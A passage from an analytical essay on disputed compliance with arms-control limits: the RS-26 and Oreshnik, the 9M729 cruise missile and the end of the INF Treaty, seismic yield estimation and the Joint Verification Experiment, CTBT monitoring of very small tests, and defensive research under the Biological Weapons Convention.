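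The bigger worry was that the missile might fall outside both treaties. CSIS says that the 2012 flight made the RS-26 an ICBM under New START. But Russia postponed an exhibition of the missile for American inspectors, planned for November 2015, and never held it. Until it held the exhibition, Russia could arguably have treated the RS-26 as a prototype that had too long a range for the INF Treaty and did not yet count under New START.

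The US government seems to have accepted that the RS-26 did not violate the INF Treaty. It described the missile that it said broke the treaty as "distinct from" the "RS-26 ICBM", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). In March 2018 a source in the Russian defence industry said that Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, had replaced the RS-26 in the state weapons plan because there was not enough money for both. Rehbein and Swegle think Russia may also have dropped the RS-26 partly to avoid a confrontation over the treaty.

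#### The Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a ballistic missile at the Pivdenmash factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile released six warheads, and each warhead released six smaller projectiles, apparently without explosives. President Vladimir Putin named the missile Oreshnik and called it new. A Pentagon spokeswoman said it was based on the RS-26, while Ukrainian military intelligence linked it to Kedr, a more recent project from the same institute. Rehbein and Swegle think it may combine features of both projects. Lewis and Stein (2024) discuss its relationship to the RS-26, which they describe as "treaty-skirting", in the podcast episode *The Oreshnik IRBM*.

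If the Pentagon was right, the critics had correctly judged what the RS-26 could become. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje*, a Czech news article, cites a CSIS estimate that the Oreshnik can fly between 3,500 and 5,470 kilometres, which would fall entirely within the range the INF Treaty had banned. But the treaty had ended five years before the attack, so Russia no longer had any reason to keep the missile's range above the limit. The Oreshnik is therefore fairly good evidence of what the design could do, but much weaker evidence of what Russia intended in 2012.

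Even if the treaty had survived, it might not have settled the Oreshnik's status. If the Oreshnik was a new type, only its own tests would have counted toward its range, but if it was still an RS-26 with a different payload, the RS-26's flight in May 2012 would have exempted it from the ban.

### The 9M729 and the lower limit

The treaty ended in a dispute over the 9M729, a cruise missile from the Novator design bureau. The US government began raising the missile with Moscow in 2013. It first accused Russia publicly in its 2014 compliance report, without naming the missile, according to FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014). Christopher Ford, a White House official, named it in November 2017, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. A year later, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats explained how Russia had tested it.

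According to Coats, Russia started the programme covertly, probably by the mid-2000s, and began flight tests later that decade. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither set of tests alone looked like work on a banned weapon, but Russian engineers learned from both that the missile could fly a banned distance and be launched from a truck.

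The long flights were ambiguous because Article VII(11) exempted some tests of missiles for ships and aircraft. The treaty did not restrict these missiles, and they are much simpler to test on land. Under the exemption, a cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if its owner launched it at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from a combat launcher, and if it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". The other side could check the launcher by satellite, but the second condition depended on what the owner planned to do with the missile.

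Russia was developing other cruise missiles at the time, and Coats thought it had counted on them for cover. An observer could have taken a long flight from the fixed launcher for a test of a naval missile, and a short flight from the mobile launcher for a test of the 9M728, a similar ground-launched missile that Washington distinguished from the one it said violated the treaty. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this partly explained why the Obama administration may not have released decisive evidence earlier, since the violation was less straightforward than some accounts had assumed.

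The ambiguity would disappear if both launchers had fired the same missile. Such a missile was plainly meant for use on land, so the exemption could not cover the long flights. The short flights would not help Russia either, because a cruise missile's range depends on how far its fuel can take it. The case therefore depended on whether both launchers had fired the same missile. In his prepared statement, Coats did not explain how American agencies had established that they had, presumably because doing so would have exposed their sources.

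The public thus had to rely largely on an intelligence judgement from one party to the dispute. But the United States gave Russia a good deal of detail. According to the Congressional Research Service, it provided the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Coats said Russia admitted the missile existed only after the Americans published its name, and then claimed it could not reach the banned ranges. Russia still refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher. If those had been tests of a naval missile, Russia could have said so and named the missile.

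Inspections could not help because the right to conduct them had lapsed in 2001, before the date Coats gave for the start of the programme. Article XI had given each side that right for thirteen years after the treaty took effect in June 1988. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, its equivalent of the ABM Treaty's consultative commission, met over the dispute but did not settle it.

#### The figure of 480 kilometres

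The Russian military defended the 9M729 at a press briefing on 23 January 2019. AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019) reported that the artillery chief, Mikhail Matveevsky, said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. The briefing also compared the 9M729 with the 9M728.

Observers at a display like this could see the dimensions of the item shown and check whether it seemed roughly consistent with the Russian description. They could not tell how much fuel was inside, how quickly the engine burned it, or whether the item matched the missiles in the tests. Most importantly, they could not tell what had flown from the fixed launcher years earlier, which was the basis of the American charge. Even a demonstration flight would have proved little, because the Russians could have filled the tank only partway.

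Hoffmann, a missile analyst writing in The Insider, independently estimated the range at about 1,728 kilometres by multiplying flying time by average cruise speed. He argued that, with realistic engine performance, the missile would need a "comically small" fuel tank to stay below 500 kilometres, as the Russian briefing had claimed it did. His estimate is necessarily rough because nobody outside Russia has measured the tank, but even a third of his figure would exceed the limit.

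The two sides' figures for the missile's range were more than a thousand kilometres apart, if Hoffmann's estimate is close to the American one, so the dispute was not the 20-kilometre quarrel over measurement error that it first appears to be. They disagreed over whether Russia had described its missile honestly, and the evidence that it had not is fairly convincing. Russia also had a known interest in escaping the ban. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, its defence minister had sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal by March 2005, around the time that Coats thinks the programme began.

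### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia replied with three accusations of its own. Coats called them false and treated them as part of the Russian denial, and their timing was probably related to the dispute over the 9M729. But each has to be judged separately against the treaty's text, and some are weaker than others.

#### Target missiles

The United States tests missile defences against rockets that imitate incoming missiles, and some of these rockets fly intermediate distances. Russia said that they were really missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The United States answered that the treaty expressly permits such boosters for research.

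The American answer relies on Article VII(12), which allows boosters that "might otherwise be considered" banned missiles if the owner uses them only to test something else. The boosters must use existing types of booster stage, different from the stages of the missiles that the treaty abolished, and must fly from fixed, above-ground launchers at named research sites. Neither side may have more than 35 such launchers. A target rocket for testing interceptors fits this description well.

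It remains unclear whether every American target missile met every condition. The treaty required each side to announce booster launches at least ten days ahead, which helped with verification, but the same article exempted the research sites from inspection. Russia could have honestly doubted whether particular launches complied, though the general claim that target missiles were illegal is hard to defend.

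#### Armed drones

Article II defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban applies if it is launched from the ground and delivers weapons. An armed drone that takes off from a runway and flies more than 500 kilometres seems to meet all these criteria. The United States replied that a drone, unlike a missile, is an aircraft that returns and can fly again.

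The word "unmanned" supports Russia's reading, and the definition does not require the vehicle to destroy itself. But other articles fit the American reading better. Article VII(4) measures a cruise missile's range "from the point of launch to the point of impact", which is odd wording for an aircraft that lands. The treaty also defines launchers as fixed launchers or mobile vehicles that raise and fire a missile, and many drones use neither. The negotiators of 1987 probably did not have reusable armed drones in mind. The parties could have settled the question with an agreed statement, and the disagreement gave neither much reason to doubt the other's honesty.

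#### Mk-41 launchers

Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41, a vertical launch system on many American and allied warships. It can fire many kinds of missile, including defensive interceptors and the Tomahawk cruise missile. The treaty had eliminated an earlier ground-launched version of the Tomahawk. The United States put launchers derived from the Mk-41 on land in Romania, and planned more in Poland, as part of a missile defence system called Aegis Ashore. Russia argued that these were banned cruise missile launchers.

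American officials replied that the sites could fire only interceptors. They said the launchers lacked the software, fire-control hardware and supporting equipment for Tomahawks, and that the United States had never tested them with a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty exempted ballistic missiles made solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, so the interceptors themselves were lawful.

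The United States had the better argument on the treaty's text. Under Article VII(7) and (8), a launcher's status depends mainly on whether a launcher of that type has contained, launched or been tested with a banned missile. Decades of firing Tomahawks from ships did not count because those missiles were not ground-launched. But this is a literal reading of a rule about past tests, much like the one Russia used to defend the RS-26, and it does not address Russia's worry about how quickly the United States could convert the sites. An outside observer cannot see the software or tell what is in a closed launch cell.

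The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. On 18 August it fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from an Mk-41 launcher on San Nicolas Island in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the system it tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore.

The test showed that the launch cells could fire a Tomahawk from land, but not that the Romanian site could do so without new equipment. It took place only sixteen days after the treaty ended, which suggests that adapting the cells was not very difficult and that preparations had begun while the treaty was still in force. If the test had taken place a few weeks earlier, it would have violated the treaty, and the two governments would then have had to argue about whether the launchers in Romania were of the same type.

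The US Army's later Typhon launcher combines a variant of the Mk-41 with supporting ground equipment. It can fire Tomahawks (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Typhon supports both the Russian claim that the cells were adaptable and the American claim that a working launcher needs more than the cells.

### After the treaty

The United States gave the 9M729 as its reason for leaving the treaty, although it also wanted missiles to match those of China, which the treaty did not bind. After the treaty ended, Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States and its NATO allies to do the same. They quickly rejected the invitation, saying that Russia had already broken its own moratorium by deploying the 9M729. Coats had reported several battalions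 of the missile in the field by late 2018.

In October 2020 Putin made a more practical offer. Americans could inspect the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to check that it held no 9M729s, and Russians could inspect the Aegis Ashore sites to check that they could not fire offensive missiles. This would have addressed the Russian concern better than the American one, because inspectors in Kaliningrad could have established whether the missile was there but not how far it could fly. Washington later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, and in the winter of 2021–22 it was open to talks on restricting such missiles. Those contacts ended when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

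Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. In a statement carried by TASS, the Foreign Ministry said the situation was moving towards the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. According to Liang, the US Army had taken the Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024, and Typhon units had joined exercises in Australia in July 2025. The US Navy had taken another launcher derived from the Mk-41 to the Danish island of Bornholm in 2023.

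The Russian statement also cited a case involving the lower range limit for ballistic missiles. American engineers designed the Precision Strike Missile to have a maximum range of 499 kilometres, but it flew farther in an October 2021 test. Its launcher, HIMARS, is a truck that also fires ordinary battlefield rockets. The ministry said the test would have made every HIMARS a banned launcher under the old treaty. This is a reasonable reading of Article VII(8), but the treaty had ended by 2021. The case does show that an American missile with an official range just under the limit could fly past it. The treaty's rule for ballistic missiles had never required anyone to find out whether a missile could do this.

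Russia and the United States now openly build missiles of the kind they once accused each other of hiding. Putin said on 1 August 2025 that the Oreshnik was in serial production, and Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko announced its arrival in Belarus that December. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* reported that Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in September 2026 that a Russian brigade with the missile was there. By then, Russia had used the Oreshnik in three known attacks on Ukraine. AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026) reported that New START ended in February 2026, so no treaty between the two countries now treats a missile with a range of 5,400 kilometres differently from one with a range of 5,600.

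## Nuclear tests near an explosive-yield limit

Unlike a missile, which can have many ranges, a nuclear explosion has only one yield, the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons of TNT. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kt. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). Both governments agreed on what the limit meant, but for much of the 1980s they disagreed about whether Soviet tests had stayed under it.

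The two leaders, rather than seismologists, chose the yield limit. A member of the negotiating delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegation left the decision to them. He expected a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and says 1,000 kilotons would have been hard to justify to other countries.

A 1976 companion treaty set the same limit for individual peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to hollow out underground storage. A peaceful explosion can also test a bomb design, and a foreign observer would struggle to tell whether it had. Because the two limits were equal, the parties could judge whether an explosion was too large without first agreeing on its purpose.

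### From a tremor to a yield

The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it relied mainly on distant seismometers. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they travel through the Earth. Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts turn these waves into a body-wave magnitude, written mb:

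mb = log(A/T) + B

A is the size of the ground motion in nanometres, T is the duration of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so each extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion.

Analysts then use a second formula, fitted to explosions of known yield:

mb = a + b log Y

Seismologists can estimate a test's yield from its seismic magnitude, m_b, using the formula m_b = a + b log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. For the main Soviet test area, Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan, *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a as about 4.48 and b as about 0.79. Because b is less than 1, ground motion grows more slowly than yield, so a modest error in magnitude becomes a larger error in yield.

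The constant a depends on the rock under the test site. Most explosions of known yield were American tests in Nevada, where the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is old and cold, and the waves pass through it with little loss. Seismometers abroad therefore record a larger tremor from an explosion there than from an equal explosion in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the bias, and for tests in the same kind of rock it is 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Sykes puts it at 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most American tests were in softer rock than the Soviet ones.

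Suppose a is 4.1 in Nevada and b is 0.75 (round figures for illustration). A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 4.1 + 0.75 × log 150, or about 5.73. With a bias of 0.4, the same test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 6.13. An analyst who puts 6.13 into the Nevada formula gets a yield of 10^((6.13 − 4.1)/0.75), or about 510 kilotons. The bias multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4, so a lawful test looks like a large violation.

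If the true bias is 0.4 magnitude units and an analyst corrects for only 0.3, the estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test is still about 204 kilotons. The American argument over Soviet compliance was largely about differences of tenths of a magnitude unit.

### Testing at exactly the limit

Even if the analysts use the correct value for the bias, their estimates will scatter, because local geology focuses seismic waves towards some stations and away from others, and because some explosions pass more of their energy into the rock than others. If a government tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will appear to be slightly above the limit.

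The US government said its seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. By convention, this means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. Typical errors are smaller, since half of all estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between about 118 and 190 kilotons. But over many tests, at least one large error becomes likely. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 devices at 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more.

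A government cannot rely on such scatter to cheat, because it cannot predict which way the error will fall. A single 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the chance of three such tests all doing so would be about one in 64,000. A government could exploit a bias that consistently made its tests look small, but only if it knew about the bias and its rival did not. The Defense Department blurred the distinction between random error and bias in 1987 when it told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The statement was literally true, but it made an unlikely error sound like something the Soviets could count on.

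The negotiators also foresaw that a test planned for 150 kilotons might come out somewhat larger, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. This was a sensible way to keep small accidents from leading to accusations, but it would have been more useful if the parties had also said how large a slight breach could be.

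### The finding of "likely" violation

In a message to Congress in January 1984, President Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty but was only "likely" to have violated the yield limit (Reagan Library, 1984). The White House's *NSDD 161*, a later presidential directive, confirmed the finding but acknowledged "ambiguities" in the pattern of Soviet testing and uncertainties in verification. A further message in March 1987 again used the word "likely" (Reagan Library, 1987).

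The accusers had two main arguments. First, several tests at Shagan River had larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Second, the largest Soviet explosions there had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years, so if the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit in those years, the later tests must have been above it.

The accusers also distrusted the bias correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) complained that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests previously estimated at 300 kilotons then counted as lawful. Jack Anderson's 1982 newspaper column *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban* dated the change to 1978 and called it secret. It reported that Soviet blasts had doubled in size afterward, and that intelligence experts suspected a leak to the Kremlin.

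The suspicion was understandable, because the US government kept its formula secret and raised the correction several times, each time making Soviet violations seem less likely. But the correction had good independent support. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Among explosions with equal surface waves, North American tests produced weaker P waves than Eurasian ones, as the theory predicted. Measurements of heat flow and of other seismic waves also supported the correction. Government panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended a larger correction based on this evidence.

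The argument from growing yields was weaker still, because it depended on the assumption that the first tests under the treaty had been at the limit. Soviet testing had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, to Kazakhstan.

Several seismologists published their dissent. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that Western estimates were generally too high and that the treaty had restrained Soviet warhead development. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to account for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further, claiming that the accusations were known to be false when first made. Its evidence was that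 the right procedures had appeared in the American scientific literature before the treaty was negotiated. This shows only that officials could have known the accusations were false.

Some experts inside the American government also disputed the charge of Soviet cheating. Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification work at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, told a Senate committee in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in 1988. It noted that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Treating those estimates as proof of Soviet cheating would therefore have implied that the United States had cheated as well.

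In August 1985 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (1985) and the House intelligence committee jointly asked the director of the CIA for the agency's studies of how to estimate Soviet yields. In 1986 the CIA adopted a larger bias correction, which reportedly cut its estimates by about a fifth. With that cut, a test previously estimated at 185 kilotons would be estimated at about 150. In 1987 the administration nevertheless kept its finding of a likely violation.

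### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Senate had still not approved the treaty, partly because the treaty's critics doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The two governments said they would respect the limit anyway. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, presented the case that remote seismology was too inaccurate to verify the limit. The Reagan administration proposed measuring every test above 50 kilotons on site with a method called CORRTEX.

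To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the explosion's shock wave expands, it crushes the cable. Equipment at the surface records how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the shock wave's speed. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can estimate the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

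The claimed uncertainty of CORRTEX was a factor of 1.3, better than the factor of two then quoted for seismology. But seismologists could already achieve about 1.3 in Nevada, because they knew the yields of past tests there, and they expected to do as well in Kazakhstan once a few explosions had been measured independently. It therefore made more sense to use CORRTEX once or twice to find the right constant for the seismic formula than to send foreign crews to every large test. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed such a calibration, and the two governments announced an agreement that December.

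The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 consisted of one explosion in Nevada and one at Shagan River, each between 100 and 150 kilotons by agreement. Each country measured the other's test on site, seismically and with shock-wave methods such as CORRTEX. The official results stayed secret, but the New York Times reported that the Americans had measured 115 kilotons for the Soviet explosion and the Soviets had measured 122. According to Sykes, both figures fitted the relationship between magnitude and yield that he and his colleagues had already derived for Shagan River.

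Analysts can calculate the constant a for a site from an explosion's measured yield and magnitude. They can then apply it to the seismic records of earlier tests, so a visit in 1988 also improved the evidence about tests in 1979. The constant still has to suit the exact location. Sykes found that magnitudes shifted by about 0.145 units from the south-west to the north-east within the Shagan River area, which is enough to change a yield estimate by roughly half.

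With these refinements, Sykes estimated that five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 exceeded 150 kilotons, the largest at 170. All five were within 13 per cent of the limit, close enough for measurement error to explain the excess. He could not rule out violations of 10 per cent or less, but he could have recognised a test of about 190 kilotons with high confidence. A 193-kiloton explosion in July 1973, before the treaty existed, gave him an example of a test that size. The charge that the Soviet Union had likely violated the limit therefore looks wrong, or at best unproven, and any excess was probably too small to matter much militarily.

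In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that let each side measure shock waves at the other's site when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons, and record large tests at seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Moscow had declared a moratorium on testing earlier that year, and the United States stopped testing after September 1992, so the protocol had little practical use.

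### The line at zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) avoided the problem of measuring yield by setting the limit at zero. Its signatories pledged in 1996 not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion", which includes peaceful ones. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty does not ban experiments on warhead components that produce no nuclear yield. In a subcritical experiment, for example, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium in an amount or arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

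A similar experiment would be illegal if the plutonium briefly sustained a chain reaction, releasing nuclear energy perhaps equal to only a few kilograms of explosive. The United States reads the treaty as banning this, though the text does not define "explosion". The chemical explosive may release more energy than the plutonium, so a distant seismometer cannot distinguish the lawful experiment from the unlawful one. Both can also use the same tunnels and much of the same equipment. When the limit was 150 kilotons, observers argued about the size of tremors that everybody could record, but a violation just above zero may produce no useful tremor.

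The International Monitoring System, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, can detect events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. Smaller tremors are hard to interpret because there are so many small earthquakes and industrial blasts. Seismic waves help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces mostly P waves, whereas rock slipping along a fault produces strong sideways-shaking waves. But a chemical explosion also pushes outward, so this method doesn't distinguish it from a nuclear one. Radioactive gas would be better evidence that a blast was nuclear, but little or none may escape from a small, well-sealed test.

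A tester can also muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The air in the cavity spreads the pressure, so less of the energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Sykes calculated that a one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in salt in a suitable part of the Soviet Union would have a magnitude of 4.46, and a fully decoupled one 2.61. The difference means about 70 times less ground motion.

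The Office of Technology Assessment judged decoupling not credible above 10 kilotons. For yields from one or two kilotons up to 10, it thought only salt would allow a large enough cavity. Below that, other rocks might work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that opponents of a test ban maximized the estimated effect by assuming conditions that favored the cheater.

#### Russia

Uncertainty about very small tests arose soon after the CTBT opened for signature. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* relayed a report that American intelligence could not determine the nature of two Russian tests in the Arctic the previous month. Russia said they had used conventional explosives. The two accounts are compatible, since the American data fitted both a lawful and an unlawful experiment.

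In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The next month his agency stated more firmly that Russia had carried out tests that created nuclear yield, but it published no dates, sizes or measurements that outsiders could check. Russia denied the charge, and the CTBTO said that its network was working normally and had detected nothing unusual. This is weak evidence of Russia's innocence, because the network would probably miss a test of the size in question.

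#### China

The State Department's 2020 compliance report raised concerns about Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang, citing extensive excavation and chambers built to contain explosions. China rejected the accusation. The evidence was ambiguous because a country doing only subcritical experiments would also need tunnels and strong chambers.

In February 2026 the United States made a much more specific charge. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reported that the official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a "yield-producing" explosion at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported that his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave more detail in Washington later that month. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw, who has a doctorate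 in nuclear engineering, said the signal fitted neither an earthquake nor mining blasts and was very probably "a singular explosion".

The CTBTO, which runs the station, was more cautious. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the station had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, both far below the level at which the network can detect nuclear tests. He said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Yeaw spoke of one explosion and Floyd of two events, so they may have disagreed even about how to read the recording.

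If Sykes's figures for explosions in salt applied at Lop Nor, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to a tightly packed explosion of about 7 tons, or to one of about 1,500 tons in a cavity large enough for full decoupling. These estimates are rough because the rock at Lop Nor is different, the calculation extends the formula well beyond most of its data, and a nearby station's magnitude may not match Sykes's scale. Even so, a yield estimate for this event depends almost entirely on whether one already believes there was a cavity.

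China's embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, so the suspicion is reasonable. But a political motive would not make the seismic analysis wrong. The American government may have other intelligence about the site, and if so it would have strong reason to show some of it to the CTBTO or to independent seismologists.

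On-site inspection could help with a dispute like this, but the CTBT allows it only after the treaty enters into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusation against China. Better data on muffled explosions could help analysts judge the 2020 signal, but would not by itself show whether the explosion was nuclear, since the American experiment produced a signal with chemical explosives alone.

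## Defensive research under the Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a laboratory's compliance depends on what its work is for. The limit on nuclear tests was a number, 150 kilotons, so seismologists could argue about whether a Soviet test had exceeded it, but the BWC has no such threshold. Honest governments also have good reason to do research that resembles a violation, since it is hard to prepare a defence against biological weapons without learning how they work.

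### What Article I bans

Under Article I, in the text reproduced by the National Academies, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two categories of items. The first paragraph covers microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and it counts protection and disease prevention as peaceful. The second paragraph covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

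The rule on agents contains the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006, notes in CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) that a state needs a permitted purpose and that the types and quantities of agents must also fit it. For anthrax bacteria, a few vials are consistent with a claim of vaccine testing, but hundreds of kilograms are not. A laboratory with no interest in diagnosing, preventing or treating anthrax would struggle to justify even a few vials.

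Quantity is a weaker clue for microbes than for plutonium, because microbes multiply. A gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would in principle become a tonne in 20 hours, since 2^20 is about a million. Real cultures slow down as they use up their nutrients, but an observer still can't infer much about next month's stock from a small stock today. Some toxins are lethal in such tiny amounts that even a research supply could be dangerous. The Washington Times (2025) reported American suspicions that China was using civilian research on seafood poisoning as a cover for developing weapons from marine toxins. Scientists trying to prevent seafood poisoning would need the same toxins.

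The Convention's rule on weapons depends on their design and has no exception for protective purposes. The United States once objected when another state reserved the right to decide for itself which items this rule covered. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the American view was that the rule covers items whose design shows that they could only have the forbidden use, and items intended to be capable of that use. Few items meet these criteria. A crop sprayer could spread a pathogen, for instance, but nothing in its design shows that its makers wanted it to.

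Defence needs many of the same agents and much of the same knowledge as attack. Researchers testing a vaccine have to expose vaccinated animals to the microbe it is supposed to stop. Engineers designing masks and alarms need to know how large the particles in a germ cloud are and how long they stay in the air. An attacker would want these results too, because an experiment that shows which strain defeats a vaccine also shows which strain to use. Some AI safety research has the same problem. Later stages of a weapons programme, such as mass production and filling bombs, have little defensive value, so the overlap there is smaller. But other states want to detect a programme well before those stages, and the Soviet Union hid even its large programme behind civilian institutes.

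### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed in the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the United States had been secretly copying the main steps a hostile state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. The work consisted of three projects run by three different agencies. It had begun under President Clinton, who had not been briefed on it, and the Bush administration intended to expand it.

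#### Clear Vision

The CIA started Clear Vision in 1997 to study how germ weapons spread their contents. It was worried about a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a fine mist, and had reports that at least one country was trying to buy some. Its spies failed to obtain a bomblet, so the agency built a replica without a fuse and some other parts that a working bomb would need. It then ran two sets of tests at Battelle, a military contractor, to measure how the replica dispersed simulants under different atmospheric conditions. Simulants are harmless substances that behave like the germs in a weapon.

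CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had started, and several departments reviewed it and concluded that it was lawful. Officials debated its legality again after the tests and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the convention barred states from building even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Another official said at the time that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The CIA ended the project in the last year of the Clinton administration but continued to insist that it had been legal.

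A Bush administration official defended the research by saying that the treaty allowed work on both microbes and munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". The official was right about microbes, but the treaty's exception for protection does not extend to munitions. A better defence would rely on the rule on weapons, which bans items designed for hostile purposes. The CIA built its replica to take measurements, and nobody could have used it in an attack.

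This defence has two problems. The Soviet engineers whose design the CIA copied had presumably meant it for war, and a bomblet that sprays germs has no obvious other use. Having no other obvious use was one of the American criteria for a banned item. The defence would also let a state build and test complete germ bombs as long as it promised only to study them. Clear Vision's bomblets were incomplete because they had no fuse, but the treaty bans developing weapons as well as possessing them, and measuring how well a bomb disperses its contents is a normal part of developing one. On the whole, the strict reading seems to fit the text better, and Clear Vision is the hardest of the three projects to defend.

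#### Bacchus

The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, identifies the second project as Bacchus, run by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agency's experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials and used it to make only simulants. They wanted to show how easily a terrorist or hostile government could build a plant that could produce pounds of deadly germs. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), they apparently also wanted to know whether such a small plant gave off "signatures" that would help investigators identify one.

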